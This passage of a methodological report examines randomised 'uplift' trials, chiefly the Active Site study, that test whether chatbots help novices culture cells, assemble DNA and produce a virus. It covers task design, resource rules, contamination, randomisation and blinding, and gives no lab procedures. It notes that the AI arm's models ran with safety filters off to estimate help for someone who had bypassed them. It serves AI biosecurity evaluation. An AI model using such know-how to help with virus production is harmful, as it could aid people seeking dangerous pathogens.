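Romero-Severson and colleagues prefer hard tasks partly because they doubt that uplift studies can rely on statistical tests. Their doubt is reasonable for a trial with ten participants, where the P value would be 0.08 even if three people in the AI arm had finished and nobody in the other arm had. They would rather collect detailed observations of how people use AI, and a task that most people cannot finish provides plenty of them. A trial whose main conclusion rests on success rates is better off with tasks of middling difficulty, such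 as cell culture, which gave Active Site its clearest evidence.

Researchers rarely know in advance how hard a task will be. Active Site's protocols proved much harder than its pilot tests and expert advice had suggested. Romero-Severson and colleagues expect that finding a task that is realistic and also reveals differences in performance will take an immense number of trial runs. They suggest starting with a realistic task and adding obstacles, such as a time limit, missing supplies or mislabelled samples. A time limit is reasonable because real projects have them too. Mislabelled samples are more questionable, because choosing a puzzle that chatbots are good at solving biases the trial towards finding that AI helps.

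### How realistic were the tasks?

A representative task resembles something the imagined actor would have to do, with equipment the actor might have. Active Site's three core tasks meet the first condition well, because each represents a necessary stage in making a virus from a known sequence.

The organisers made the tasks more realistic by giving participants goals without instructions. A participant might have to keep cells alive over several generations, but the task description contained no method and did not define its terms. Handing everyone a good protocol would have removed much of what a search engine or a chatbot could contribute. The recruitment notice had advertised step-by-step protocols and supervised work, so either the plan changed or the notice described it badly.

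Active Site's stock list served a similar purpose. It included irrelevant items so that participants could not infer part of the method from what was available. For assembling DNA, the AI arm made its first requests sooner than the internet-only arm but asked for the correct materials at about the same rate. If the laboratory had set everything out in advance, the trial could not have shown this difference between speed and accuracy.

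The trial allowed unlimited attempts because an amateur can also try again after a failure. Participants needed repeated attempts at pipetting, with a median of eight in the internet-only arm and five in the AI arm. But this rule means the trial measured whether people could complete a task within eight weeks, not whether they could do so reliably. Participants also had free supplies, whereas an amateur would have to pay for each new attempt.

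Other features, particularly the ready-made laboratory and the simplified, separate tasks, made the work easier than a real project. The virus is also generally considered simpler to make than influenza, as Active Site acknowledges. A fully equipped laboratory is unlike what a lone amateur with little money would have.

Some conditions were harsher than in real life. Participants had only 156 hours, could not study the subject at home and had no mentor. Active Site says it deliberately made the conditions very challenging to see whether AI would help.

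These simplifications could bias the measured uplift in either direction. Leaving out the purchasing and planning probably raised success rates in both arms. It may also have removed work that suits a chatbot, since finding suppliers and drawing up a budget are largely reading and writing. If so, the trial understated how much AI helps with a whole project. But each additional stage also gives a beginner another chance to fail for reasons that no chatbot can fix, so the trial could instead have overstated that help. Only a trial that included the missing stages could settle this, and safety limits how far any trial should go in combining them.

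### Separate tasks, gates and free choice

In a segmented design, people can attempt each part even if they failed the one before. This shows where they get stuck and lets researchers test every part properly. In the Los Alamos pilot, by contrast, each day's work depended on the previous day's. Only one person in the internet-only arm reached the third day on the first attempt, so the pilot provided almost no evidence of how hard that day's work was without AI.

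Active Site went further by supplying fresh materials for separate tasks, but it still required people to pass some tasks before starting others. So many people failed the pipetting task that on the second day the organisers introduced an easier pass mark for moving on, and after ten days they let everyone through. Without these changes, failing this warm-up exercise could have kept people from attempting the rest of the trial.

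Participants still had to succeed at cell culture before attempting the virus task, so the virus result partly reflects how many people got that far. In the internet-only arm, 42 people succeeded at cell culture and 9 of them went on to produce the virus (21%). In the AI arm, 53 succeeded at cell culture and 14 of them produced the virus (26%). At the internet-only arm's rate, about 11 of those 53 would have produced it. So roughly two of the AI arm's five extra successes came from more people reaching the virus task, and three from a higher success rate on it.

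Even this calculation is only a guide, because random assignment made the 76 and the 77 comparable, but not the 42 and the 53 who reached the virus task. If AI helped some weaker participants through cell culture, the AI arm's group at the virus task would have been less able on average, and the comparison would understate how much AI helped there. People in the AI arm also tended to pass cell culture earlier, which gave them more time for the virus task.

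Releasing tasks at different times and letting participants choose among them cause similar problems. For logistical reasons, the RNA task opened only in session 23, leaving 17 sessions, or 68 hours, for participants who were often still busy with other tasks. Participants also decided how to divide their time, and a chatbot's advice could have influenced that decision.

The comparison between the full arms is still fair for each task. It measures whether access to AI changed how many people succeeded under these rules, including the effects of gates, timing and choice, but it does not isolate whether AI made people better at that particular kind of work. To measure that, researchers could give everyone the same number of hours on each task and supply healthy cells to anyone starting the virus task. This would make the trial somewhat less realistic, because deciding what to do next is part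 of running a project and a model might help with it.

### Objective scoring

Romero-Severson and colleagues want outcomes that depend as little as possible on an observer's judgement. They prefer a measured quantity to a note that someone got "a high yield", and would record what people typed into a chatbot rather than guess what they were thinking.

Active Site's tasks are good choices because their results can be checked. Instruments counted living cells, read the sequence of the assembled DNA and measured the amount of virus. For the DNA and RNA tasks, participants submitted their own analysis, which staff checked. The trial also recorded web searches and conversations with the models.

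Setting the pass mark takes judgement even when results are measured objectively. To succeed at assembling DNA, for instance, a participant had to produce both molecules with no errors that mattered. Someone who got only one of them exactly right failed, and the count of successes does not distinguish that person from someone who never started.

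## What may the internet-only group use, and what may the AI group use?

A trial can only show what AI adds to the resources the comparison group already has, so the choice of those resources determines which question the trial answers. Paskov and colleagues found that some studies limit the comparison group to basic internet search or tools without AI, while others offer human experts or alternative software.

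Language models complicate the choice of what each group may use, because people who use a chatbot still use search engines and watch videos. Active Site therefore gave both arms the same internet access and added language models to one. Its trial measured what AI adds to internet access, not whether AI is better than the internet.

### What the internet-only arm could use

Active Site wanted to model a novice who learns laboratory skills from public sources, without help from other people. Hong and colleagues list the rules and the reasons for them.

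| Resource | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines, ordinary websites, video | Allowed | Novices commonly use them to learn about biology and laboratory work |
| Image search | Allowed | It helps people identify unfamiliar equipment and materials |
| Research databases, online courses, textbooks | Allowed | Anyone can read them |
| Question-and-answer sites, forums, social media | Read only | Old answers are public, but posting a question could bring live help |
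| Chatrooms, messaging, email | Blocked | They would let participants get live help from other people |
| Language models, AI summaries in search results | Blocked | They are what the trial is testing |

Participants worked on laptops and phones supplied by Active Site, and the organisers blocked AI tools on both the devices and the network. AI features within permitted sites, such as the summaries above search results or Reddit's AI answering tool, are harder to block than a chatbot's own website. The organisers blocked every AI tool they knew of, but a list of banned sites cannot cover tools its makers don't know about.

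Both arms could use these resources only during their four-hour sessions, and the rules barred everyone from studying the topics at home. This gave all participants the same number of hours and limited permitted use to devices that Active Site could monitor. The organisers had to rely on participants' honesty outside the laboratory.

### What the AI arm had in addition

Active Site limited the AI arm to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI because these scored best on biology benchmarks related to the tasks. It blocked models from other companies, such as Grok, so that the quality of AI help would vary less between participants. People could switch between the permitted models or use several at once. OpenAI's models accounted for about 42% of the text, Google's for a third and Anthropic's for a quarter.

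Letting participants choose their models suits a trial of what novices can get from the best AI available. It may also improve their results, because people can ask one model to check another's answer, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out. But it doesn't suit a company deciding whether to release a particular model. Active Site's result can't be divided by company, because participants chose their own models, and those who preferred Claude may have differed from those who preferred Gemini.

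Testing each company's models separately would require an arm for each, and therefore many more participants, though the extra arms may be simple to organise, as METR's essay argues. Active Site calculated that it needed about 75 people per arm, so a trial with three AI arms and one arm without AI would have needed about 300. Splitting the existing AI arm three ways would have left about 26 people using each company's models.

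The models ran without their usual safety filters, which can make a model refuse a question or give a harmless but unhelpful answer. Turning the filters off lets researchers measure how much a model could help someone who had bypassed them or found an equally capable model without any. The result may overstate how much help an ordinary customer would get.

The software around a model is also part of the treatment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving both arms the same interface, with an inactive placeholder where the comparison arm's AI would be. Otherwise, the effect of a better interface could be mistaken for the effect of a better model. Active Site came fairly close to this by giving everyone the same devices and a custom homepage. A poor interface can also make a capable model look useless. When Romero-Severson and colleagues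 tried out their Los Alamos pilot with AI that used video, voice and text, its interface was less refined than those of public chatbots, and they found that this made some of their problems worse.

### Why both arms had AI training

Before random assignment, all participants took a four-hour course on writing good prompts, using images and documents, and dealing with made-up answers from a model. The exercises were not specific to any company's product and included no examples from the study's tasks.

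If participants have no training, a trial may mostly measure how unfamiliar they are with chatbots. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that someone who has never used generative AI will probably show little uplift, but might succeed at the same task after six months of learning to use it. Most specialists consulted for *STREAM (ChemBio)* thought that participants should have training or experience when the aim is to find the most a model can do.

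Training everyone, including people who will then have no AI for eight weeks, keeps researchers from mistaking the effect of the course for the effect of the models. A course for the AI arm alone could teach its members some biology by accident. The course was also held before assignment, so nobody could pay less attention because they knew they were in the internet-only arm.

The disadvantage is that the trial can't show whether the training helped, because there was no untrained group. Its result applies to people who have had a four-hour course, which is only as long as one of the 39 laboratory sessions. Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies could train participants more intensively and more often. That would be sensible for a trial of how much a determined person could get out of a model, but a trial of how ordinary students use chatbots might do better with no training. The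 course may also have caused a problem, because it taught the internet-only group how to make good use of tools they were not supposed to use.

### Fixed models or the latest ones?

The AI arm began with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5 on day 28 of the 39 study days, and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35.

As a result, the tasks tested different sets of models. Half of the AI arm had succeeded at cell culture about a week before GPT-5 became available, so that result mostly reflects the models available in early summer. The RNA task opened on day 23, and participants could use GPT-5 on 12 of the remaining 17 days. Claude Opus 4.1 became available with five days left, too late to make much difference to the results.

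The comparison between the arms is still fair, because everyone in the AI arm got the new models at the same time. Paskov and colleagues explain that the serious problem arises when participants in the same arm use different versions at the same time. If the system changes for everyone at once, the trial can still give a valid estimate of the changing system's effect over that period, but not of any single model's effect.

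Some changes to a model are hard to notice. In an interview, one practitioner described finding, while designing a study, that a model had begun refusing many more requests although its name had stayed the same. The earlier version was no longer available. If this had happened unnoticed halfway through a three-month trial, the researchers would have combined results from two different treatments and reported them as one.

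To prevent this, researchers can ask the company to keep one version available for the whole study and record the exact version each participant uses. Fixing the version makes it clear what they tested and gives others a chance to repeat the work. But it depends on the company's cooperation, and the results go out of date sooner. The Active Site paper appeared almost eight months after the trial began. If the organisers had kept to the original models, even the newest would have been at least that old by then.

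Whether a trial should fix the model version depends on what the result is for. A company testing a particular model should fix it, because otherwise the trial may not test that model. Active Site wanted to know what novices could do with the best AI available in mid-2025, and a real novice would have switched to GPT-5 when it came out, so letting the models change was reasonable, especially since the paper gives the dates.

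A trial could also have combined the two approaches by giving GPT-5 to a randomly chosen half of the AI arm. That would have measured what the new model added, but with fewer than 40 people in each half and 12 days left, it could have detected only a very large effect. METR's essay suggests that if policymakers ever need constant evidence, researchers could run a continuous trial, recruiting new participants as new models appear. It would also have to keep recruiting for the internet-only arm. Novices in 2027 will have had more practice with AI than those in 2025, and the internet they search will be different, so comparing new AI results with old internet-only results would be unfair.

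### Is the comparison fair?

The internet-only arm may have performed worse than novices would in real life, because its members couldn't ask anyone for help. At home, a beginner can post a photograph on a forum, email a supplier or phone a friend who studied biology. The ban on contacting people applied to both arms, but it limited the internet-only arm more. Someone in the AI arm who didn't understand an instruction could still ask a chatbot to explain it, while someone in the internet-only arm had to find a page that did.

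The trial may therefore exaggerate how much AI adds for a university student, who normally has classmates and teachers to ask. The rule is more realistic for a person with harmful aims, who would have good reason not to describe the project to strangers. Researchers could let both arms post questions, but the results would then depend on who happened to reply, and some replies might come from people who had asked a chatbot.

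In another respect, the internet-only arm may have been too strong. Active Site could block the AI summaries at the top of a search page, but it had no practical way to block every article written with AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warned in August 2025, the last month of the trial, that AI-generated content could expose comparison groups to AI's influence. If that content was accurate, the internet-only arm got some of the benefit of AI, and the measured uplift was smaller than it would have been against a group with no exposure to AI. If the content was wrong, it wasted people's time and made the uplift look larger.

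Nobody has measured how much AI-written text the participants read, so it is impossible to say which of these distortions was greater. They affect only the comparison between the arms. Only four of the 77 people in the AI arm succeeded at all three core tasks, and different rules for the internet-only arm would not have changed that number.

### Why an AI-free internet is becoming artificial

A few years ago, researchers could create an internet-only arm by giving people an ordinary web browser, but Active Site had to build a version of the internet with the AI removed. As more websites add AI features, this version will become less like what real novices use.

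Some developers specify the comparison by date instead. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, Anthropic has described a comparison group's resources as "2023 level". The idea is clear but hard to put into practice. If a team hid all web pages published since 2023, for example, the comparison group would also lose newer videos and product information. Part of any advantage for the AI arm might then come from having more recent information.

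People are also becoming less willing to work without AI. When METR (2026) surveyed software developers in one of its trials, between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR concluded that the trial was missing the tasks on which AI would have helped most, and that its estimate of the benefit was probably too low.

The same thing couldn't happen at Active Site, where the organisers set the tasks. But people who rely heavily on AI may not volunteer for a study that gives them an even chance of spending eight weeks without it, or may leave when they learn which arm they are in. About the same number of people dropped out of each arm at Active Site, so there is no sign that many left for this reason in 2025. Organisers of future trials may find it harder to keep their internet-only participants.

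An AI-free arm is still worth having as a fixed reference point. A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues described a "boiling frog" problem, in which the comparison keeps moving along with the technology, so each change looks small. Suppose each of five successive models raises novices' success rate by four percentage points. Five trials, each comparing a model with the one before it, would probably all find no significant difference, although the success rate had risen by 20 points. Comparing the latest model with an AI-free internet would show the whole increase.

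However, a comparison with the AI-free arm does not show what releasing the fifth model would change. The first four models are already available, so withholding the fifth would prevent only the last four points. A regulator who wants to know how far AI has changed what novices can do needs the AI-free arm as a fixed reference point, while a company planning a release also needs a comparison with the tools people already have.

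### Other possible comparisons

Researchers could replace the internet-only arm, or add to it, in several ways.

| Comparison arm | Question that a comparison with the AI arm would answer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The internet and an older model | How much does the new model add to the AI people already have? | The difference may be small, so the trial must be large |
| The internet and a human mentor | How close does AI come to a good teacher? | Mentors differ in skill and are expensive |
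| Textbooks only | How much do the internet and AI together add to printed knowledge? | The effect of AI is mixed up with the effect of the internet |
| The internet and the same models with safeguards on | How much help do the safeguards withhold? | Harmless tasks may not trigger the safeguards |

A textbook-only arm would be the least useful of these. Participants in both of Active Site's arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Losing video would probably hold novices back considerably, so a large advantage for the AI arm might have little to do with AI. Researchers could avoid this by taking the internet away from both arms, but few people who can use a chatbot have no access to the web.

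Testing safeguards is useful but difficult when the trial's tasks are harmless. A well-designed filter should allow questions about such tasks, so participants with the safeguards on might do just as well as those with them off. That wouldn't show that the safeguards fail when someone asks about a dangerous virus. If the filters did get in the way, the trial would show that they hinder legitimate users, which is worth knowing but doesn't measure protection against misuse. An arm with safeguards on would still be useful in a trial about education, because students have that version of the AI.

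A mentored arm would be most useful for interpreting a result like Active Site's, in which hardly anyone finished. If novices with a good teacher mostly succeeded in the same 156 hours, the low success rates in the other arms would reflect the limits of the internet and of AI. If they mostly failed too, the tasks were probably too hard for the time available, and we couldn't reasonably expect any chatbot to have helped many people finish.

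A mentored group would also let readers compare any uplift from AI with the benefit of having a mentor. In the invented trial from the start of this report, 20% of people succeeded with the internet alone and 30% with AI. If 70% succeeded with a mentor, AI would have closed a fifth of the gap between the internet-only and mentored groups. A mentored group of perhaps 20 people could be enough to distinguish a success rate near 70% from one near 10%. The expert help at Los Alamos doesn't provide this comparison because both arms received it.

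### When the internet-only arm uses AI anyway

In a randomised trial, contamination means that people in the comparison arm get the treatment they are supposed to go without. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues to expect much more cheating in AI trials than in drug trials. A patient who isn't given an experimental drug probably can't get it elsewhere, but anyone can go home and open a chatbot.

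Active Site's monitoring software recorded which programs and websites people used on the study's devices, and for how long, but not what they did on their own phones in the evening. Blocking and monitoring therefore work well during sessions but give almost no protection afterwards. Paskov and colleagues report several other ideas, including rewards for following the rules and an amnesty at the end for participants who admit to breaking them. But a large bonus for success gives the comparison arm a reason to cheat.

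Contamination can make the benefit of AI look smaller than it is. In the invented trial, each arm has 50 people, and AI raises the chance of success from 20% to 30%. Suppose 10 people in the internet-only arm secretly use AI and benefit from it fully. Of the 40 who follow the rules, 8 succeed, and of the 10 who don't, 3 succeed. The internet-only arm's success rate is then 11 out of 50, or 22%, so the measured gain is 8 percentage points instead of 10.

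In general, the measured gain equals the true gain multiplied by the share of the internet-only arm that followed the rules. Smaller effects are harder to detect, so the trial also needs more participants to have the same power.

| Share of internet-only arm secretly using AI | Its success rate | Measured gain | Risk ratio | Participants needed, compared with no contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
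| 0% | 20% | 10 points | 1.50 | 1 |
| 10% | 21% | 9 points | 1.43 | about 1.2 times as many |
| 20% | 22% | 8 points | 1.36 | about 1.6 times as many |
| 50% | 25% | 5 points | 1.20 | about 4 times as many |

These figures assume that secret users benefit as much as people in the AI arm do. Someone who asks a chatbot only one question will probably benefit much less, and so will distort the result less.

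### How much contamination was there at Active Site?

Active Site asked the 76 people in the internet-only arm, when they finished or left the study, whether they had used an AI tool during it. Sixty-five said never, two said once, two said occasionally (in no more than a quarter of sessions) and seven did not answer.

The answers are hard to interpret because the question, as Hong and colleagues print it, doesn't mention the laboratory tasks. Most of these people were students, and it would be surprising if 65 of them had not used a chatbot at all during the summer of 2025. They probably thought the question was about the study, and the paper treats their answers that way. Some may also have been reluctant to admit breaking a rule.

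Even so, contamination is unlikely to have hidden a large effect. The researchers had planned for a gain of about 22 percentage points. That gain would have shrunk to about 20 if the four people who admitted using AI had benefited fully from it, and to about 18 if the seven who gave no answer had also used it and benefited fully. The upper limit of the confidence interval for the actual result was a gain of 6.9 points. To shrink the planned gain that far, about 52 of the 76 people would have had to use AI secretly and benefit fully from it.

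Contamination also can't explain why the AI arm did slightly worse on the primary outcome, because it shrinks the difference between arms without reversing it. Only nine people succeeded in total, so chance is enough to explain the result.

Researchers can also try to correct for contamination. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends comparing everyone as assigned in the main analysis and checking the result with an estimate called the complier-average causal effect. This is the effect on people who use AI if they are assigned to it and don't otherwise. Researchers calculate it by dividing the difference in success rates by the difference in AI use. For cell culture, the AI arm's success rate was 13.6 percentage points higher. About 97% of that arm used AI, compared with the 5% of the internet-only arm who admitted using it, a difference of 92 points. Dividing 13.6 by 0.92 gives about 14.8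 points, so the correction makes little difference here.

The calculation treats using AI once as equivalent to using it for eight weeks, and it assumes that being assigned to an arm affects success only through AI use. The second assumption could fail if, for example, people were so disappointed to be in the internet-only arm that they stopped trying.

A cruder approach is to remove the people who broke the rules. Hong and colleagues did this as a check and report that leaving out the four people changed none of their conclusions. This is weak reassurance for the primary outcome, because the result would not have been significant whichever four people were removed. Even if all four had been among the five people who succeeded in the internet-only arm, removing them would have left one success among 72 people in that arm and four among 77 in the AI arm, with a P value of about 0.2.

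Removing rule-breakers can also introduce bias. Those who use a chatbot at home may be the most determined members of the internet-only arm, or the ones struggling most. The AI arm contains similar people, but researchers can't identify them, so they stay in the analysis. This is a good reason to use exclusions only as a check.

### When participants help one another

Information from AI can also reach the internet-only arm through other people. A participant with AI might repeat a chatbot's explanation to a friend in the other arm. This spillover shrinks the measured effect, as contamination does, but it is harder to detect because the friend can truthfully deny having used an AI tool. Active Site recruited participants from around Boston, partly through local universities, so some may well have known each other. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that drawing participants from a single organisation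 carries the same risk.

Help between participants in the same arm causes a different problem. If four people in the AI arm share everything they learn, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the trial will provide less information than the number of participants suggests. For example, if everyone in an arm of 76 shared tips in groups of four, and this produced a modest correlation of 0.1 between results within each group, the arm would provide about as much information as 58 people working alone. An analysis that ignored this would give confidence intervals that were too narrow.

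To limit contact between arms, researchers can put them in separate rooms, schedule them at different times or recruit people from many different places. Active Site used separate rooms. This keeps participants from seeing the other arm's screens, but it creates another risk because people in a laboratory share equipment. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives the example of someone who contaminates a laboratory hood with germs and spoils the samples of the people who use it next. This would affect both arms if they shared the hood, but only one if they had separate rooms, and the resulting difference would look just like an effect of AI. Swapping the rooms halfway through would reduce this risk, as would recording equipment problems in each room.

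## Who can be kept from knowing which group a participant is in?

When the arms work in separate rooms, anyone who enters a room can see whether the participants there have a language model. People who know a participant's arm can change a trial's result without meaning to. A scorer who expects AI to help may pass a borderline sample from the AI arm, and an analyst may find a reason to exclude a case that doesn't fit what they expected.

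### Random assignment, concealment and blinding

Researchers have three protections against this kind of bias, each for a different stage of a trial. Random assignment places participants in arms by chance. Allocation concealment keeps the people who enrol participants from learning the next assignment in advance. After assignment, blinding keeps people from knowing which arm a participant is in.

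A recruiter who can see the next assignment on a random list can still bias the trial. If the next place is in the internet-only arm, the recruiter might ask a promising applicant to come back tomorrow, when a place in the AI arm comes up. The arms would then differ from the start, and blinding the scorers later wouldn't remove that difference. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies the standard guideline for reporting randomised trials, researchers can always conceal upcoming assignments, even in trials where they can't blind people. Trials with poor or unclear concealment tend to report larger effects than trials with good concealment.

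### How Active Site drew the arms

Active Site assigned all 153 participants in a single batch, so recruiters could not find out the next participant's group in advance. The remaining risk was that someone would run the randomisation several times and keep the set of assignments they preferred. Nobody outside the team can rule this out if the random numbers come from a researcher's own computer.

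In the trial by Hong and colleagues, an independent statistician assigned participants to groups using public random numbers from a beacon run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST describes such a beacon as publishing a new 512-bit random string at regular intervals, for example once a minute. The researchers had publicly registered in advance which timestamps they would use, so nobody could predict the numbers at registration or swap them for more favourable ones later. The program that turned the numbers into assignments is public, so an auditor with the list of participants could repeat the draw and should get the same assignments. However, someone who could reorder the list after seeing the random numbers could still look for a favourable draw, so the list needs a timestamp too.

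The statistician who made the random draw uploaded the group assignments directly to the trial's database, which hid them from the staff. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* recommends keeping the person who makes the draw separate from the people who run the trial.

The program randomised participants separately for the morning and afternoon sessions, because each arm had its own room and each session needed enough workstations. Hong and colleagues call the method simple randomisation, which normally means a coin toss for each person. But 153 coin tosses give a split as even as 76 and 77 only about 13% of the time, and could easily have left one room overcrowded. The program may instead have divided each session's list in half at random. That would be just as fair, since fixed group sizes are a problem only when people join one at a time and a recruiter can work out which places are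 left.

### What chance leaves uneven

Random assignment prevents systematic differences between the arms, but chance differences remain. In the AI arm, 12 of the 77 participants had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with 3 of the 76 in the internet-only arm. If this were the only education level compared, a gap at least this wide in either direction would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Hong and colleagues report a P value of 0.256 for education because their test compares all the levels at once, and the arms were similar at most of the others.

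Neither figure suggests a problem with the randomisation. The paper reports 27 such tests for the full analysis set, on characteristics from age to perfectionism, and the smallest P value is 0.209. Anyone who searches within the categories of these characteristics will find some imbalance.

The AI arm had 11 more successes at cell culture, and its extra graduates may explain some of them. If a degree raised a person's chance of success by 20 percentage points, nine extra graduates would account for about two of the 11, which is a small reason for caution about the cell culture result. The imbalance doesn't explain the primary outcome, because more graduates should have helped the AI arm, which did slightly worse.

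Researchers can reduce chance differences between the arms by balancing them on traits that are likely to matter. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* suggests that some balancing of this kind may be useful in trials with fewer than about 200 participants, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends measuring AI literacy and subject expertise before randomisation and balancing the arms on both. Active Site balanced the arms only on session times. It gave the reasoning test, the best known predictor of success at cell culture, at the end of the trial, too late to use the scores for balancing. Those who took the test had similar average scores in the two arms, 115.5 and 114.4. A future trial that assigns everyone at once could test people first, pair those with similar scores and randomly assign one member of each pair to each arm.

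### Hiding the arms from the staff

The Active Site paper describes the trial as "investigator-blinded", but such labels are vague. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a survey of 200 trials described as double blind. Across these trials, researchers had blinded 18 different combinations of people. Going through the roles one by one is clearer.

| Role in the Active Site trial | Knew the arms? | What could go wrong if they knew |
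|---|---|---|
| Participants | Yes | They may try harder, give up or drop out because of their arm |
| Two sample couriers | Yes | They could treat samples differently or let something slip |
| Staff who scored samples | No | They could repeat disappointing readings or check one arm's work more leniently |
| Attendance committee | No | It could bend the rules to keep or exclude particular people |
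| Investigators and analysts | No | They could choose the analysis that gives the answer they expect |

Hong and colleagues gave each participant two aliases. Participants went by a pseudonym such as "Wise Wolf" for everyday activities and labelled their samples with a separate code, which they had to keep secret. A staff member who saw Wise Wolf working in the AI room therefore could not tell which tube was Wise Wolf's. The codes were also out of sequence, so neighbouring codes did not show which participants were in the same group.

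Whoever collected the tubes would see which room they came from, so Active Site gave the job to two coordinators who had no part in designing the study, scoring samples or analysing data. Samples from the two arms were then mixed and scored in batches, to keep scorers from working out which room a tube came from by when it arrived.

The three-member attendance committee used attendance logs and task completion times to decide who belonged in the per-protocol set. The rules also required participants to have used their assigned resources at least once. Attending a training event counted as use, so the committee could apply this rule without seeing chatbot records, which would have revealed a participant's arm. The analysts wrote their plan and code before unblinding, when they learned who was in which arm.

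### Instrument readings and judgement calls

Instruments produced most of Active Site's measurements. A cell counter displays the same number whether or not its user knows the participant's group, so blinding matters less here than it would for grading essays. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* gives death from any cause as an example of an outcome where blinding the assessors is unlikely to matter. Studies of past trials usually link a lack of blinding to exaggerated effects, but some find no such link.

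Even when a machine takes the measurement, people decide what to do with the reading. If a sample falls just short of the pass mark, a technician may suspect a faulty measurement and run it again. That is reasonable if it happens equally often in both arms, but if it happens only in the AI arm, some of that arm's near misses will become successes.

Some of Active Site's scoring also depended on judgement. When staff checked participants' analyses of their DNA, they didn't count certain mismatches with the target, including some that the sequencing method itself tends to introduce, so someone had to decide which mismatches counted. Written definitions limited the room for favouritism but probably didn't eliminate it.

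The largest judgement was to lower the pass mark for the virus task, because participants had received only small amounts of DNA to work with. The researchers did this after the trial ended but before unblinding. Whoever chose the new mark may well have seen the results, but couldn't pick one that favoured either arm without knowing which arm each participant was in. Only nine people achieved the primary outcome, so two decisions in the AI arm's favour would have put it ahead, which is a good reason to blind the scorers even when the measurements look objective.

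Good instruments also don't prevent bias earlier in the experiment. In the Los Alamos pilot, mass spectrometry confirmed the product, so the result depended little on anyone's judgment. But Romero-Severson and colleagues describe no blinding, and the experts who helped volunteers write prompts knew who had ChatGPT. An expert who hoped AI would succeed might have helped the ChatGPT group sooner or given them better hints. The instrument would then have detected a protein that the participant could not have made alone.

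The pilot's paper also reports that the ten volunteers were divided at random, but it gives no procedure. With so few people, even a properly random division could leave the arms unequal in ability. If three of the ten were unusually capable, all three would be in the same arm one time in six.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend that several observers take notes independently, which would guard against one person's bias but not against an expectation they all share. If a future study has to offer participants help, it could give everyone the same written hint after the same length of time, or have an expert in another room answer questions that don't mention where the participant's information came from.

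### Where the arms could have leaked

Supervision is probably the weakest point in Active Site's blinding. Hong and colleagues report that all study staff except the two couriers were blind to the arms. Yet safety officers watched participants throughout, and an officer who sees a room full of people typing into chatbots will work out which arm it is. The paper doesn't explain how the officers fit into the blinding. They gave no technical help, which limited their influence on the results, but they could still have encouraged one room more than the other or talked to the scorers.

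Written records could also have revealed which arm a participant was in. Participants kept laboratory notebooks in shared online folders, where a line such as "ChatGPT suggested this" would have identified the arm. The analysis that participants submitted for the DNA task might have contained phrases that sounded like a chatbot's. Requests for materials were a weaker clue, since the AI arm tended to make its first requests sooner. The notebooks and requests would matter only if the people who scored the work saw them, and the paper doesn't specify who had access.

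Hong and colleagues report no test of whether the blinding worked. A simple test would be to ask scorers to guess which arm each sample came from. If they guessed correctly for 60 or more out of 100, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because random guessing would reach that score only about 3% of the time. The scorers should guess before they see the result. Otherwise, a scorer who believes that AI helps will assign the successful samples to the AI arm, and if AI does help, those guesses will often be right even if the blinding worked.

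There is no evidence that group assignments leaked, and the trial's main result gives little reason to suspect that a leak mattered. A scorer biased towards AI would have raised the AI arm's success rate, but that arm finished slightly behind on the primary outcome. Bias against AI is possible, but it would have required staff who wanted AI to fail or who overcorrected for their own hopes that it would succeed. For cell culture, where the AI arm did better, the count was automated, which left the least room for favouritism.

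### Participants always know

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* credits Benjamin Franklin with the first use of blinding in an experiment. He blindfolded people so that they couldn't tell when he was applying mesmerism, a then fashionable healing technique, which showed that it was a sham. A chatbot can't be hidden from the people using it, because they have to read its replies and type into it.

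Knowing their group may change how participants behave. Those with AI may start out confident and persist through early failures, or they may enjoy the novelty and lose interest later. Those without it may feel disadvantaged and either give up or work harder to prove that they can manage without it.

Participants in the internet-only arm of Active Site's trial had some reason to be disappointed. In a survey at the fifth session, they rated the usefulness of language models at 4.0 out of 5 on average, slightly above the AI arm's 3.8. But there is little sign that they gave up. Average effort scores were 5.7 in both arms in the first week, and 5.4 in the internet-only arm and 5.1 in the AI arm by the last week. Frustration fell in both arms. These are self-reports, and people who had already left couldn't answer in the last week, but the similar dropout numbers in the two arms also suggest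 that the internet-only participants didn't give up.

The same questionnaire asked participants about their performance, and on this question the arms did differ in the first week, averaging 5.0 in the internet-only arm and 5.8 in the AI arm. The difference is hard to interpret because the standard version of the questionnaire gives higher scores to worse performance, and Hong and colleagues don't say whether they scored it that way. If higher meant better, participants in the AI arm may have been more confident from the start, or they may just have noticed that they were passing the pipetting task sooner.

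Any extra persistence in the AI arm is part of the effect of having a chatbot. Disappointment in the internet-only arm, however, is a bias created by the trial itself, since someone who never expected a chatbot wouldn't be discouraged by not getting one.

In the invented trial, each arm has 50 people, and the success rate is 20% in the internet-only arm and 30% in the AI arm. If five people in the internet-only arm gave up out of disappointment, that arm would lose about one success and its rate would fall to 18%. The measured gain would then be 12 percentage points instead of 10, even though the AI was no more helpful.

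Researchers can't remove this effect, but they can try to limit it by promising the internet-only arm access to the AI after the study, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests on ethical grounds. They can also avoid presenting one arm as better. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* gives the example of a diet trial in which researchers told participants that every diet was healthy and that each was considered the best by some experts. In an uplift trial, researchers could honestly tell volunteers that some people learn more from videos than from chatbots.

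### Could a weaker model serve as a placebo?

In a drug trial, the comparison group can take a dummy pill that looks like the real one. The nearest equivalent here would be to give everyone a chatbot with the same interface, using a strong model for one group and a weak model for the other, and not tell participants which they had. Both groups could then expect similar help, at least at first.

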